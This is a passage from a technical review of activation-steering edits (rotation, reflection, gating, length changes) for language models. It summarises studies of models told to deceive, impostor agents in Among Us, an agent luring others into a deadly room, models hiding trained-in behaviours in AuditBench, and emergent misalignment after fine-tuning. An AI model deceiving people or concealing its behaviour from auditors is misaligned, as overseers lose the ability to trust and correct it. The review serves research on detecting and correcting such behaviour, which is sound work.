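The quarter turn from the first section can be made from two reflections. Reflecting (x,y) across the diagonal swaps its coordinates, giving (y,x), and reflecting that across the vertical axis reverses the first coordinate, giving (−y,x). The toxic activation goes from (4,3) to (3,4) and then to (−3,4). The mirrors are 45 degrees apart, and the turn is twice that angle, 90 degrees. Doing the reflections in the opposite order gives a quarter turn clockwise.

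Two reflections also produce a rotation when an activation has thousands of coordinates. Each reflection changes the activation only along one direction, so the two together change it only within the plane that contains both directions. The calculation takes two dot products and two subtractions.

### Turning by an angle and turning to an angle

A fixed-angle rotation adds the same angle to every activation's current angle. A target-angle rotation moves every activation to the same angle, wherever it started. If the plane contains the concept direction v and a perpendicular direction w, and h_P is the part of the activation inside the plane, the target-angle edit is

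h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ v + sin θ w)

This rotation removes the activation's component in the plane and replaces it with a vector of the same length at angle θ. The table shows both kinds of rotation on the two activations from the first section. An angle of 180 degrees means fully civil.

| Activation | Angle before | Turned by 90° | Turned to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (4,3) | 36.9° | (−3,4) | (−5,0) |
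| Civil (−1,3) | 108.4° | (−3,−1) | (−3.16,0) |

The fixed-angle rotation keeps the two activations 71.6 degrees apart. The target-angle rotation discards their original angles, so it can't be undone, but it guarantees which side every activation ends up on, because the new score is always ‖h_P‖ cos θ. Unlike projection, it doesn't make the scores equal. The two activations end up with scores of −5 and −3.16 because their lengths inside the plane differ.

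How far a rotation turns an activation depends on the choice of plane. For example, the activation (4,3,12) has length 13 and a third coordinate outside the plane of the first two. A quarter turn in that plane gives (−3,4,12), which is only 31.6 degrees from the original. In a plane that contains the whole activation, a quarter turn moves it by the full 90 degrees.

### Householder Pseudo-Rotation

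Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observed that activations at the same layer have roughly the same length and looked for an edit that would preserve it. They train a linear classifier and a small neural network at each layer they edit. The edit has four steps:

1. The classifier labels the activation as truthful or untruthful. Its boundary passes through zero. Truthful activations stay as they are.
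2. If the activation is untruthful, reflect it about the boundary.
3. The network predicts an angle δ between 0 and 180 degrees from the activation.
4. Turn the original activation by δ toward its reflection, within the plane that contains both.

If ω is the angle between the activation and its reflection, the result is

h′ = (sin δ / sin ω) h_reflected + (sin(ω − δ) / sin ω) h

For example, let the first coordinate of the activation (4,3) measure untruthfulness. Its reflection is (−4,3), and the angle ω between them is 106.3 degrees. If the network predicts an angle of 60 degrees, the activation rotates to (−0.60,4.96), just across the boundary. If it predicts 40 degrees, the result is (1.14,4.87), still on the untruthful side. The predicted angle therefore determines where the activation ends up after it turns in the plane and direction set by the reflection.

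To train the network, Pham and Nguyen took a true and a false answer to the same question and measured the angle between the two answers' activations at each token position. The network learned to predict this angle for the false answer and zero for the true one. They used 45% of the 817 TruthfulQA questions for training, 5% for choosing settings and 50% for testing, and edited activations in the five layers with the most accurate classifiers.

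The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to the true answer. The additive method is Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al., 2023).

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| Addition | 33.7 | 39.9 | – |
| Reflection alone | 30.1 | 35.9 | 53.8 |
| Full method | 51.8 | 52.3 | 55.0 |

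The standard errors are 2.3 to 2.5 points, so reflection alone had no clear effect on any model, and the full method had no clear effect on Mistral. On Llama 2, the full method corrected 28.9% of all answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong, while addition corrected 6.4% and turned 2.2% from right to wrong.

The full method also left Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text at 13.7, the same as without an edit. The fair comparison is with the addition that scored 33.7%, which used strength 15 and had a perplexity of 14.2. Addition at strength 50 raised perplexity to 133.7. The full method's perplexity may be low because the classifier and the network leave most ordinary text almost unchanged, in which case it is weak evidence about whether large turns are harmless.

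### Why the angle helped so much

Reflection alone gave poor results, so Pham and Nguyen conclude that moving an activation to the right side of the boundary isn't enough. Two further explanations fit their numbers, but these are inferences, not claims from their paper.

One possible explanation is that reflection was a small edit. It turns an activation by twice the angle between the activation and the boundary. If the score is a tenth of the activation's length, the turn is only about 11 degrees. The network may predict much larger angles, because the true and false answers in a training pair usually have different words at the same position. Turning the same activation by 60 degrees would change its score from 0.10 of its length to −0.81, whereas reflection would change it to −0.10. Reaching −0.81 with the general formula from the first section would take an edit strength β of about 9.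 Testing reflection at such strengths would show whether predicting the angle helps or whether any large edit would work as well.

The other explanation is that the classifier supplied the answers. In the multiple-choice test, Pham and Nguyen run the model on each candidate answer and compare the probabilities. The classifier has learned from true and false answers to other questions in the same benchmark. If it labels a candidate as untruthful, the edit rotates that candidate's activations, which could make its remaining words less probable. The model's score would then rise even if the edit only disrupted the answers that the classifier rejected.

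Two results suggest this. First, the three models scored 30%, 36% and 54% before editing but all scored between 52% and 55% afterward, as expected if similar classifiers were making the decisions. Second, most of the advantage disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Pham and Nguyen counted how often an answer's wording overlapped more with correct reference answers than with incorrect ones. This happened for 38.4% of Llama 2's answers without an edit, 41.6% with addition and 42.3% with the full method. For Llama 3, the figures were 43.3%, 41.3% and 44.7%.

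Word overlap is a crude measure of truth, so it could miss a real improvement. A better test would rotate the same activations by the same angles but in random planes. If multiple-choice accuracy still rose, most of the gain would come from the classifier rather than from the choice of plane.

The other tests were also multiple-choice, so they don't settle the matter. The full method raised accuracy on Toxigen, a test about toxicity, by 1.0 point for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 6.6 for Mistral. Llama 2's accuracy on a set of simple ethical questions rose from 21.7% to 60.9%, but all the percentages for that test are multiples of 1/23, so the gain was probably nine questions out of 23.

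### Angular Steering

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) lets the user choose the angle instead of predicting it. The method computes a difference of means at every layer and uses the one most similar to the others as the concept direction v. The second direction is the main direction along which these differences vary between layers, with its component along v removed. The method then rotates activations to the target angle in the plane of these two directions, using the same plane at every layer. A variant edits only activations with a positive score. In the main experiment, the models' refusal rate rose and fell with the target angle.

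They also compared their plane with the plane that contains v and the activation itself. Without an edit, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B's text was 2.6. Across all the target angles, it never exceeded 2.7 when they rotated in their plane, but it reached 33.5 in the other plane. They attribute this to unrelated concepts in the activation's own plane. How much of the activation is rotated may matter just as much. A half turn in a plane that contains the whole activation reverses every coordinate, while a half turn in their plane reverses only the part of the activation that lies in that plane.

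Vu and Nguyen describe addition and projection as special cases of rotation. This is true for a single activation if one restores its original length after the edit. Adding −6 to the toxicity score, the first coordinate, changes (4,3) to (−2,3), which rotates its direction by 86.8 degrees. The same addition changes (−1,3) to (−7,3), which rotates its direction by only 48.4 degrees. With more than two coordinates, the plane of rotation also differs between activations. No single rotation matches an addition on a whole population of activations, so the edits aren't interchangeable.

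### The disputed proof about length

Vu and Nguyen's target-angle formula always preserves an activation's length, because it leaves the part outside the rotation plane unchanged and replaces the part inside with one of equal length. *Selective Steering* includes a proof that the formula doesn't preserve length, but the proof relies on the false assumption that setting the angle to 0 should leave the activation unchanged, and then shows that it usually doesn't. The angle in the formula is the one the activation is turned to, so setting it to 0 turns (4,3) into (5,0), which is a different activation with the same length.

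*Selective Steering* proposes rotating activations by a fixed angle, but only at layers where the average scores of the two classes have opposite signs. This rule excludes layers where both averages are on the same side of zero. At those layers, a half turn, like a reflection about zero, could move both classes far outside their usual range.

*Selective Steering*'s method preserved other abilities better. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 88% without an edit. With each method at the angle that steered most strongly, it scored 0% with Angular Steering, 85% with the variant that edits only activations with positive scores, and 88% with *Selective Steering*'s method. The choice of layers could explain these differences, as could the change from a target angle to a fixed one. Preserving length can't explain them, since all three methods do it.

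### A weak result on sycophancy

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared Angular Steering with other methods on three models and three datasets. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a user's wrong answer, and a response counted as sycophantic if it agreed with the user. For each model and dataset, they chose the setting that reduced sycophancy most.

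| Method | Largest reduction in sycophancy (points) | Largest increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Addition | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 15.4 | 14.5 |

Angular Steering could make models more sycophantic but could hardly make them less so. On one dataset, Gemma agreed with the user 61% of the time without an edit, 88% at 90 degrees and 85% at −90 degrees. The angle made little difference on Llama.

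Chen and colleagues also object that increasing the angle doesn't reliably strengthen the behavior. They found an average rank correlation of −0.29, where 1 would mean that honesty always increased with the angle. This isn't a fair test of a rotation, because the score follows a wave as the angle changes. It can rise steadily over at most 180 degrees, and their settings spanned at least 240, from −90 to 150. The small reduction in sycophancy is a more serious problem, although it comes from a single implementation by researchers who were proposing a rival method.

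### Choosing a target for each activation

Spherical Steering (Zejia You, Chunyuan Deng and Hanjie Chen, 2026) rotates each activation in the plane that contains it and v. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method compares the activation with v and −v, and rotates it toward v only if −v is a sufficiently better match than v.

The angle between the activation and v determines their cosine similarity, which is the score divided by the activation's length, so one can set a target cosine instead of a target angle. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a single target causes the largest turns in activations that have little to do with the concept. With a target of 0.5, an activation with a cosine of 0.45 turns by 3 degrees, while one with a cosine of 0.02 turns by 29 degrees. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random activation typically has a cosine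 of about 0.016 with v, so a single target can disturb the activations for most of the text.

The remedy is to set the target to a constant times the absolute value of the activation's current cosine. If the constant is 1, the formula leaves activations with positive scores unchanged and reflects those with negative scores. AlterRep, the 2021 method from the previous section, applies this rule to each component at its basic setting. Larger constants turn the activations further toward v.

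Rotating an activation toward v in the plane that contains them both also preserves the direction of the part perpendicular to v, and this seems to matter. Aparin and Gaintseva turned that part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while keeping the activation's length and its cosine with v fixed. Perplexity rose by 22–23% on average, and by 32–43% when they turned the perpendicular part toward directions along which activations vary most.

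### Do activations have a standard length?

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* argues that edits should preserve an activation's length because activations at a given layer have nearly the same length. It treats them as points on a sphere and restores each activation's original length after the edit.

Aparin and Gaintseva found that how much activations vary in length depends on the model. They measured activations three quarters of the way through seven models, using ten collections of text. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of the length was 6–9% of the mean for Llama and Qwen models but 53% for Gemma-2-9B. For generated tokens, it was 11–21% for the six instruction-tuned models and 90% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

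The activations of some models are nowhere near a sphere. An edit can still restore length by rescaling each activation to its own original length instead of a common one. But where lengths normally vary by half, a 20% change is not unusual.

The argument that length carries no information about the concept is stronger. In Aparin and Gaintseva's classifier test from the first section, toxicity classification accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 84.0% with full activations, 83.9% with rescaled ones and 53.1% with lengths alone. Gemma showed the same pattern despite the large variation in its activation lengths. But an edit could still do damage by changing the length or leaving it unchanged.

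### Comparing edits at the same angle

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits that differ in whether they keep an activation's length and whether they give every activation the same cosine with v. The table shows each edit applied to two invented activations, with v = (1,0) pointing toward the desired concept and a target cosine of 0.6.

| Edit | Keeps length? | Same cosine for all? | (0,4) becomes | (4,3) becomes |
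|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 3 | No | No | (3,4) | (7,3) |
| Addition of 3, length restored | Yes | No | (2.4,3.2) | (4.60,1.97) |
| Matched addition | No | Yes | (3,4) | (2.25,3) |
| Turn by 36.9° toward v | Yes | No | (2.4,3.2) | (5,0) |
| Turn to the target | Yes | Yes | (2.4,3.2) | (3,4) |
| Turn to the target, 20% longer | No | Yes | (2.88,3.84) | (3.6,4.8) |

Matched addition chooses a different amount for each activation so that all of them reach the target. With r for the activation's length, c for its current cosine and γ for the target, the amount is

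α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

All six edits give (0,4) the same direction, but they differ on (4,3), which started with a cosine of 0.8. The edits with a fixed target reduce this cosine to 0.6, weakening a concept that was already strong enough.

The experiment used the same datasets and models (1 to 70 billion parameters) as the classifier test. Aparin and Gaintseva estimated each direction from 256 pairs and edited every token at one layer. They tried target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For edits that don't give every activation the same cosine, they searched for the strength at which the average cosine matched the target.

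Restoring an activation's length after an ordinary addition made little difference. Rotating by a fixed angle also keeps the length, but at strong settings it raised perplexity much more than addition with restored length did. Keeping the length doesn't guarantee fluent text, even when the average cosine is the same. How the rotation is distributed across tokens also matters.

Comparing matched addition with turning to the target isolates the effect of length, because both edits give each activation the same direction. At strong settings, matched addition produced much lower perplexity and kept more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Matched addition leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged, while turning to the target shrinks that part to keep the activation's length fixed. If the cosine with v starts at 0 and the target is 0.7, matched addition makes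 the activation 40% longer, while turning shrinks the part at right angles to v to 71% of its original size.

### What a longer activation changes

Aparin and Gaintseva then varied only the length, multiplying activations by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2 after rotating them to the target. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, averaged over models and datasets, and the change in the steering task's score in percentage points.

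| Target cosine | Perplexity, 10% shorter | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task score, same length | Task score, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At the strongest setting, making activations 20% longer cut perplexity from 152 times its normal value to 84 times. At either level, the model has lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text. The task score was also lower than at settings of 0.3 or 0.5, so there would be no reason to use the strongest setting.

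At a target of 0.3, length barely mattered. This was probably the most useful setting, since it gave nearly the largest improvement on the task and raised perplexity much less than 0.5 did. In practice, turning activations less is better. If a strong turn is unavoidable, keeping their length exactly the same is a poor choice. A 20% increase, the largest that Aparin and Gaintseva tried, may not be the best either, because perplexity at the two strongest settings was still falling at that point.

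### How length can matter when every layer rescales its input

These results are puzzling at first, because the model rescales an activation before each attention module or MLP reads it. Vu and Nguyen argue that this makes direction, and not length, the thing that matters. But the module adds its output to the original activation, not to the rescaled copy. Leaving out constants, the rule is

new activation = h + f(h/‖h‖)

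where f is the module's output. Making h longer doesn't change what the next module reads or adds. It does make the module's output smaller in proportion to h.

Suppose an edit produces (−3,4) and the next module adds (2,0), partly restoring the toxicity. The sum is (−1,4), so the module has turned the activation back by 23 degrees. If the edited activation had been twice as long, the sum would have been (−6,8) + (2,0) = (−4,8), and the module would have turned it back by only 10 degrees. Later layers therefore have less influence over the direction of a longer activation.

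A longer activation could explain the lower perplexity. After a large rotation, later modules receive unusual inputs and may add unhelpful outputs to the activation, but these displace less of the existing information if the activation is longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. But the next module's input is rescaled to be the same whatever the activation's length, so any extra capacity can help only when module outputs are added to the activation.

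An experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that length matters, although they don't discuss it in those terms. Their method multiplies an activation's components in a subspace associated with sycophancy by k² and the rest by k. They also tried a version that uses k^1.5 and k^0.5 instead. Both versions scale the components in the subspace by k relative to the rest, so the resulting activations have almost the same direction and differ mainly in length. The directions differ slightly because the method subtracts a constant vector before scaling and adds it back afterwards. The first version reduced sycophancy by up to 15.4 points on average, and the second by up to 7.9. The rank correlation between k and honesty was 0.92 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

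The argument about sums applies only to edits in the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen instead edit the rescaled copy of the activation that each module takes as input. This copy is not rescaled again, so lengthening it would give the module a larger input than usual. Keeping the length fixed is therefore a sensible precaution. The residual stream still contains the original activation, so they have to repeat the edit before every module.

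## Editing only the activations on the wrong side

In the first section's example, addition and reflection did harm only because they also edited a civil activation that needed no change. Most activations in ordinary use need no change either, since most text has little to do with any one concept.

A gate avoids this by checking the score first. It applies the edit only if ρ is above m for toxicity, or below m for honesty. AlterRep, an early example, flips only the components with the wrong sign. The check takes almost no time. On Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without an edit, and 60.8 and 61.3 with two gated edits. However, a gate doesn't determine how far to move the activations it selects, and its boundary can be in the wrong place.

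### Three rules for how far to move

Herbster and colleagues compared ungated addition with two gated edits. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the honest training examples' scores, Δ the gap between the honest and dishonest means, and α an adjustable strength.

Addition: h′ = h + αΔv, for every activation

Target move: h′ = h + (μ + ασ − ρ)v, if ρ < m

Reflection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, if ρ < m

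The target move is a gated projection, because it gives every activation it edits the same score, μ + ασ. The reflection is the first section's general formula with edit strength β = 2α.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reuses the honesty direction for Qwen3.6-27B and reports its values at layer 32. The boundary is almost zero, the honest mean is 2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and the dishonest mean is −2.76. The table shows what the three formulas give for a few scores at the lowest strengths the experiment used (1 for addition, 0 for the target move and 1 for reflection).

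| Score before | Addition | Target move | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.38 | 2.62 | 4 |
| −2.76 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| −0.1 | 5.28 | 2.62 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 6.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.62 | 8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |

Reflection moves each activation by twice its distance from the boundary, so an activation at −4 moves by 8 and one at −0.1 moves by 0.2. The target move shifts the activation at −0.1 by 2.72 but leaves one at +0.1 unchanged, so two nearly identical activations can end up far apart.

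The strengths that worked best for honesty on Qwen were much higher: 5 for addition, 36 for the target move and 4 for reflection.

| Score before | Addition | Target move | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 22.9 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| −2.76 | 24.1 | 22.4 | 19.3 |
| −0.1 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 27.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.62 | 29.5 | 2.62 | 2.62 |

At strength 4, β is 8, so the "reflection" puts an activation seven times as far from the boundary as it started. The target of 22.4 is also extreme. By a rough calculation from Casey and colleagues' measurements, it is about 11 standard deviations above the mean for honest tokens. It is 36 standard deviations above the honest mean if the standard deviation is taken over whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens do.

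### Honesty against instructions

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3.6-27B system prompts, or standing instructions, to misbehave, then tested whether an edit could restore the good behavior. For honesty, they trained the classifier on the 50 scenarios described in the first section and tested the edits on 112 others. For compassion, they used 50 emotionally difficult messages, with warm and dismissive replies written by the model, and tested on 40 more. After developing the methods, they added toxicity as a third trait to see whether the results carried over.

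A language model, GPT-oss-120B, rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer and several strengths, and chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. They appear to have chosen the settings using the same prompts they report results for, so the scores are probably a little too high.

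| Trait and model | Good prompt, no edit | Malicious prompt, no edit | Addition | Target move | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, Llama | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Honesty, Qwen | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Compassion, Llama | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Compassion, Qwen | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
| Non-toxicity, Llama | 89 | 20 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| Non-toxicity, Qwen | 92 | 21 | 86 | 92 | 93 |

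All three edits recovered much of each trait, with coherence between 87 and 95. For honesty on Qwen, addition closed 78% of the gap between the malicious and the good prompt, the target move closed 56%, and reflection closed 37%. The standard errors are about 3 or 4 points, too small to explain these differences. Both gated edits were at the highest strength tried, so they might have done better with a wider range of strengths.

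These scores come from editing every token, including those in the malicious prompt. When only the tokens the model generated were edited, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42. So much of the effect seems to come from weakening the malicious instructions as the model reads them.

### What each edit cost

To measure side effects, Herbster and colleagues ran the edited models on ordinary tasks without a malicious prompt. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 82.2% without an edit. The table shows how many points Llama lost with each edit at the strength chosen for that edit.

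| Direction | Addition | Target move | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | about 13 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Compassion | about 7 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Reflection did the least damage for both traits. Addition did the most damage for compassion, but for honesty the target move did more damage than addition. On Qwen, both gated edits kept accuracy within about 2.5 points of the unedited model's, while addition reduced it for compassion. The gated edits' advantage over addition is clearest for compassion on Qwen, where they also restored more of the trait.

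In the toxicity tests on Llama, a judge compared the edited model's replies to ordinary requests with the unedited model's, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss in quality. Addition won 37% of the comparisons at strength 1 and 6% at strength 3, the strength at which it scored 85 for non-toxicity. The target move won between 44% and 51% at all strengths, and reflection between 49% and 53%. The win rates come from edits at layer 29 and the non-toxicity scores from edits at layer 26, so addition may have done less damage at the layer where it scored 85.

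Addition also made long conversations more repetitive. In 20 conversations about honesty, the edited model played someone responsible for a scandal, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A simulated user asked about a different part of the scandal in each of five turns. Another 40 conversations, of ten turns each, tested compassion. All three edits restored the trait throughout. Addition reused the most sentences from earlier turns and reflection the fewest, with the target move in between. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with addition and stayed stable with reflection.

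Because reflection restored less honesty than the other two edits, some of its lower cost may simply come from changing the model less.

### When neutral text falls below the boundary

Herbster and colleagues attribute the target move's large loss on Llama to the position of the boundary. Their classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest answers about mistakes. An MMLU question is neither, so training did not determine which side of the boundary it would fall on. On Llama, activations from neutral text fell around or below the honesty boundary, so the gate applied the edit to much of the text it should have left alone.

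Reflection used the same boundary at the same layer. An edit at a single layer can't change the scores that the gate checks at that layer, so on the same text the two edits changed exactly the same activations. The difference between losing 16 points and losing 3 must come from how far each edit moved those activations. A misplaced boundary does less harm when the edit moves nearby activations only a short distance, as reflection does. With the Qwen values, a neutral activation at −0.1 would move by 22.5 under the target move and by 0.8 under reflection.

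The classifier's accuracy in training is a poor guide to how often such errors occur. On Qwen, the classifier separated the averaged training responses perfectly, but the gate acts on single tokens. Casey and colleagues checked over 2,400 tokens from replies to prompts that pressured the model to lie. They found that 29% of the tokens written under an honest system prompt were below the boundary, and 21% of those written under a dishonest one were above it. This overlap may also explain why addition, which has no gate, restored more honesty on Qwen than the gated edits.

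*Activation capping*, a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), uses a gentler target. Its direction points from activations in which the model plays another character toward those of its usual assistant persona. If the score is below a threshold τ, the method raises it to τ:

h′ = h − min(ρ − τ, 0)v

With a threshold of 2, scores of −3 and 1.9 both become 2, and a score of 4 stays at 4. Capping therefore projects an activation onto the boundary only if its score is below the threshold. Unlike the target move, it barely changes an activation just below the threshold. The threshold was the 25th percentile of scores across 912,000 responses, some in character and some not, and was close to the average score of the model's usual responses. Capping at 8 layers of Qwen3-32B or 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona,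 with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Even a threshold based on so many responses can be wrong for other kinds of text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared the threshold, which comes from English text, with Qwen3-32B's average activations in 31 languages when it answered ordinary questions without playing a character. Only English was above the threshold, so capping would change the model's average state in the other 30 languages. Those with the least text on the web tended to be furthest below it. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure whether capping harmed answers in those 30 languages, but testing for side effects only in English would miss any such harm.

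A simple precaution is to run a gate on ordinary text in every language and format the model will handle and count how often it allows the edit.

### Does the honesty direction work elsewhere?

Herbster and colleagues applied the same honesty direction to four other settings. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Llama answered honestly 53.6% of the time without an edit, 81.2% with the target move, 77.1% with addition and 75.5% with reflection. Qwen's rate rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, depending on the edit. The gated edits had no clear advantage over addition on MASK, but a gate mainly prevents side effects, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

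The direction also worked after fine-tuning had changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Applying the original model's direction raised honesty to 79.4% with the target move and 74.6% with reflection. Other misbehavior was harder to correct. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and the two edits lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

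In the game Among Us, two impostors win by deceiving the rest of the crew. Editing only the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate on Llama from 49% to 95% with the target move and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues left addition out because it damages other abilities, so the impostors could have lost by playing badly. The same objection applies to the target move, which lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. The 80% win rate with reflection is therefore better evidence that honesty changed the outcome.

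In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates a model that hides a trained-in behavior and won't admit to it. Investigators who could edit the model with the target move or reflection found the behavior 83–91% of the time, compared with 42–44% without an edit and 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty edit. Herbster and colleagues credit the improvement to both the gated edits and their new training scenarios. They didn't test addition with the new direction, so we can't tell how much the gate or the rule for moving activations contributed.

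Casey and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Herbster's, tested the target move in a game where four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food and one is deadly, and only one agent knows which. That agent isn't told to deceive the others, but it can do better by staying silent or steering someone else into the deadly room. Without an edit, Qwen3.6-27B did one or the other in 86% of 49 games. With the target move at strengths of 0, 12, 24 and 36, the rate fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0%. Training the model for honesty, instead of editing its activations, lowered the rate to 6%.

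The strongest edit could make the model repeat itself at length, but a 300-character limit on its private notes prevented this during these games. In a replay without the limit, the model at strength 36 repeated a four-sentence block for 976 tokens, and the block came back in 14 consecutive turns.

### How much of the benefit comes from the gate?

The two gated edits, the target move and the reflection, differed from addition both in having a gate and in their rule for how far to move. The comparison did not include addition with a gate, or either of the other edits without one.

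The worked scores suggest a partial answer, though this is an inference and not a finding from the paper. On Qwen, addition at strength 5 moves every score by 26.9, while the target move at strength 36 moves scores between −4 and 0 by 22.4 to 26.4. At these strengths, the target move is close to addition with a gate that selects only activations on the wrong side, so comparing the two shows roughly what the gate does. The gate apparently reduced damage when neutral text was on the right side of the boundary, but gave no protection on Llama's honesty direction, where much of the neutral text was on the wrong side. Reflection helped there by moving the wrongly selected activations less.

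Other studies gate addition itself. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) tested two gates for reducing toxicity in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. One applies the edit only when an activation is similar enough to a chosen direction, and the other scales the edit by a classifier's output. At the same level of toxicity, both gave lower perplexity than ungated addition.

Fereidouni and colleagues then added a separate gate for each coordinate. The gate leaves a coordinate alone if its values don't reliably separate toxic from civil examples, or if its current value is at least as likely in a civil example as in a toxic one. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the MMLU score to fall by at most 3%. Within those limits, the classifier gate alone reduced Gemma's rate of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the coordinate gates reduced it to 0.48%. The further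 reduction is surprising if the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning, as Elhage and colleagues argued. Because the edit now skips some coordinates, it no longer moves activations exactly along v.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* applied the same gate to addition and three other edits, all fitted on TruthfulQA, in Llama 3.1 8B. The gate uses an activation's distance to the nearest examples of the unwanted behavior, so it depends on whether the text resembles the training data. With the gate, all four edits kept accuracy on MMLU and school mathematics close to the unedited level, but scored 1.8 to 4.5 points lower on TruthfulQA than without it. A gate can therefore prevent most of the damage to unrelated tasks whichever edit it controls, at least when those tasks look very different from the training examples. Gating is harder for dishonesty,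 which can occur in almost any kind of text.

The missing control in Herbster and colleagues' experiment is addition with their gate:

h′ = h + αΔv, if ρ < m

A test of gated addition should use the same direction, boundary and layer as the other edits, with strengths adjusted so that all of them restore the same amount of honesty. Any difference from ordinary addition would then come from the gate, and any difference from reflection would come from reflection moving each activation in proportion to its error. On Llama, it would also help to weaken the target move until honesty fell from 77 to reflection's 62. If the target move still lost much more accuracy on MMLU, the proportional rule would explain reflection's advantage. If the losses became similar, that advantage would have come mostly from restoring less honesty.

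## Measuring damage to unrelated abilities

The comparison of LEACE-Switch with MidSteer showed that an edit's coefficient is a poor measure of its strength, so comparing edits at equal coefficients can make the weaker one look safer. The honesty experiment had a similar problem, since reflection reduced accuracy the least but also restored the least honesty.

### A test at matched effect

A fairer test compares the damage edits do when they achieve the same effect:

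1. Use the same model, concept direction, layer and tokens for every edit, and gate either all of the edits or none.
2. Run each edit at many strengths, measuring the intended effect and the damage each time.
3. Plot damage against effect, with one curve per edit, and compare the curves at the same effect.
4. Repeat with random directions.
5. Choose one setting for each edit and test it on new prompts without changing it.

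Damage should be compared at strengths that give the same gain in honesty. Suppose addition raises honesty by 40 points and lowers accuracy by 6, while rotation raises honesty by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 3. If a weaker addition also raises honesty by 20 points but lowers accuracy by only 1, addition does less damage for the same gain.

Projection and reflection about the same boundary share one curve, so the test can show which edit strength β gives the best trade-off.

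In step 4, a fair random-direction control moves activations as far as the real edit does, or disturbs the model's output as much. Simply projecting out a random direction doesn't achieve this. An activation of length 200 with 4,096 coordinates might have a score of 50 along the concept direction, but its score along a random direction is typically about 3. Projecting out the random direction then moves the activation by about 3 instead of 50, so it does little damage simply because the edit is small.

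In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used both kinds of control for addition, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination. Some random vectors had the same length as the real one, and others changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by about as much as the real one did. The real vectors shifted the probability of the target behavior by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the controls hardly shifted it.

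Raj also followed step 5. For each model, behavior and direction of steering, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping drops in scores on three multiple-choice tests within a limit. Raj then repeated the tests on new questions.

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength (of 56) | Cases that passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
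| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

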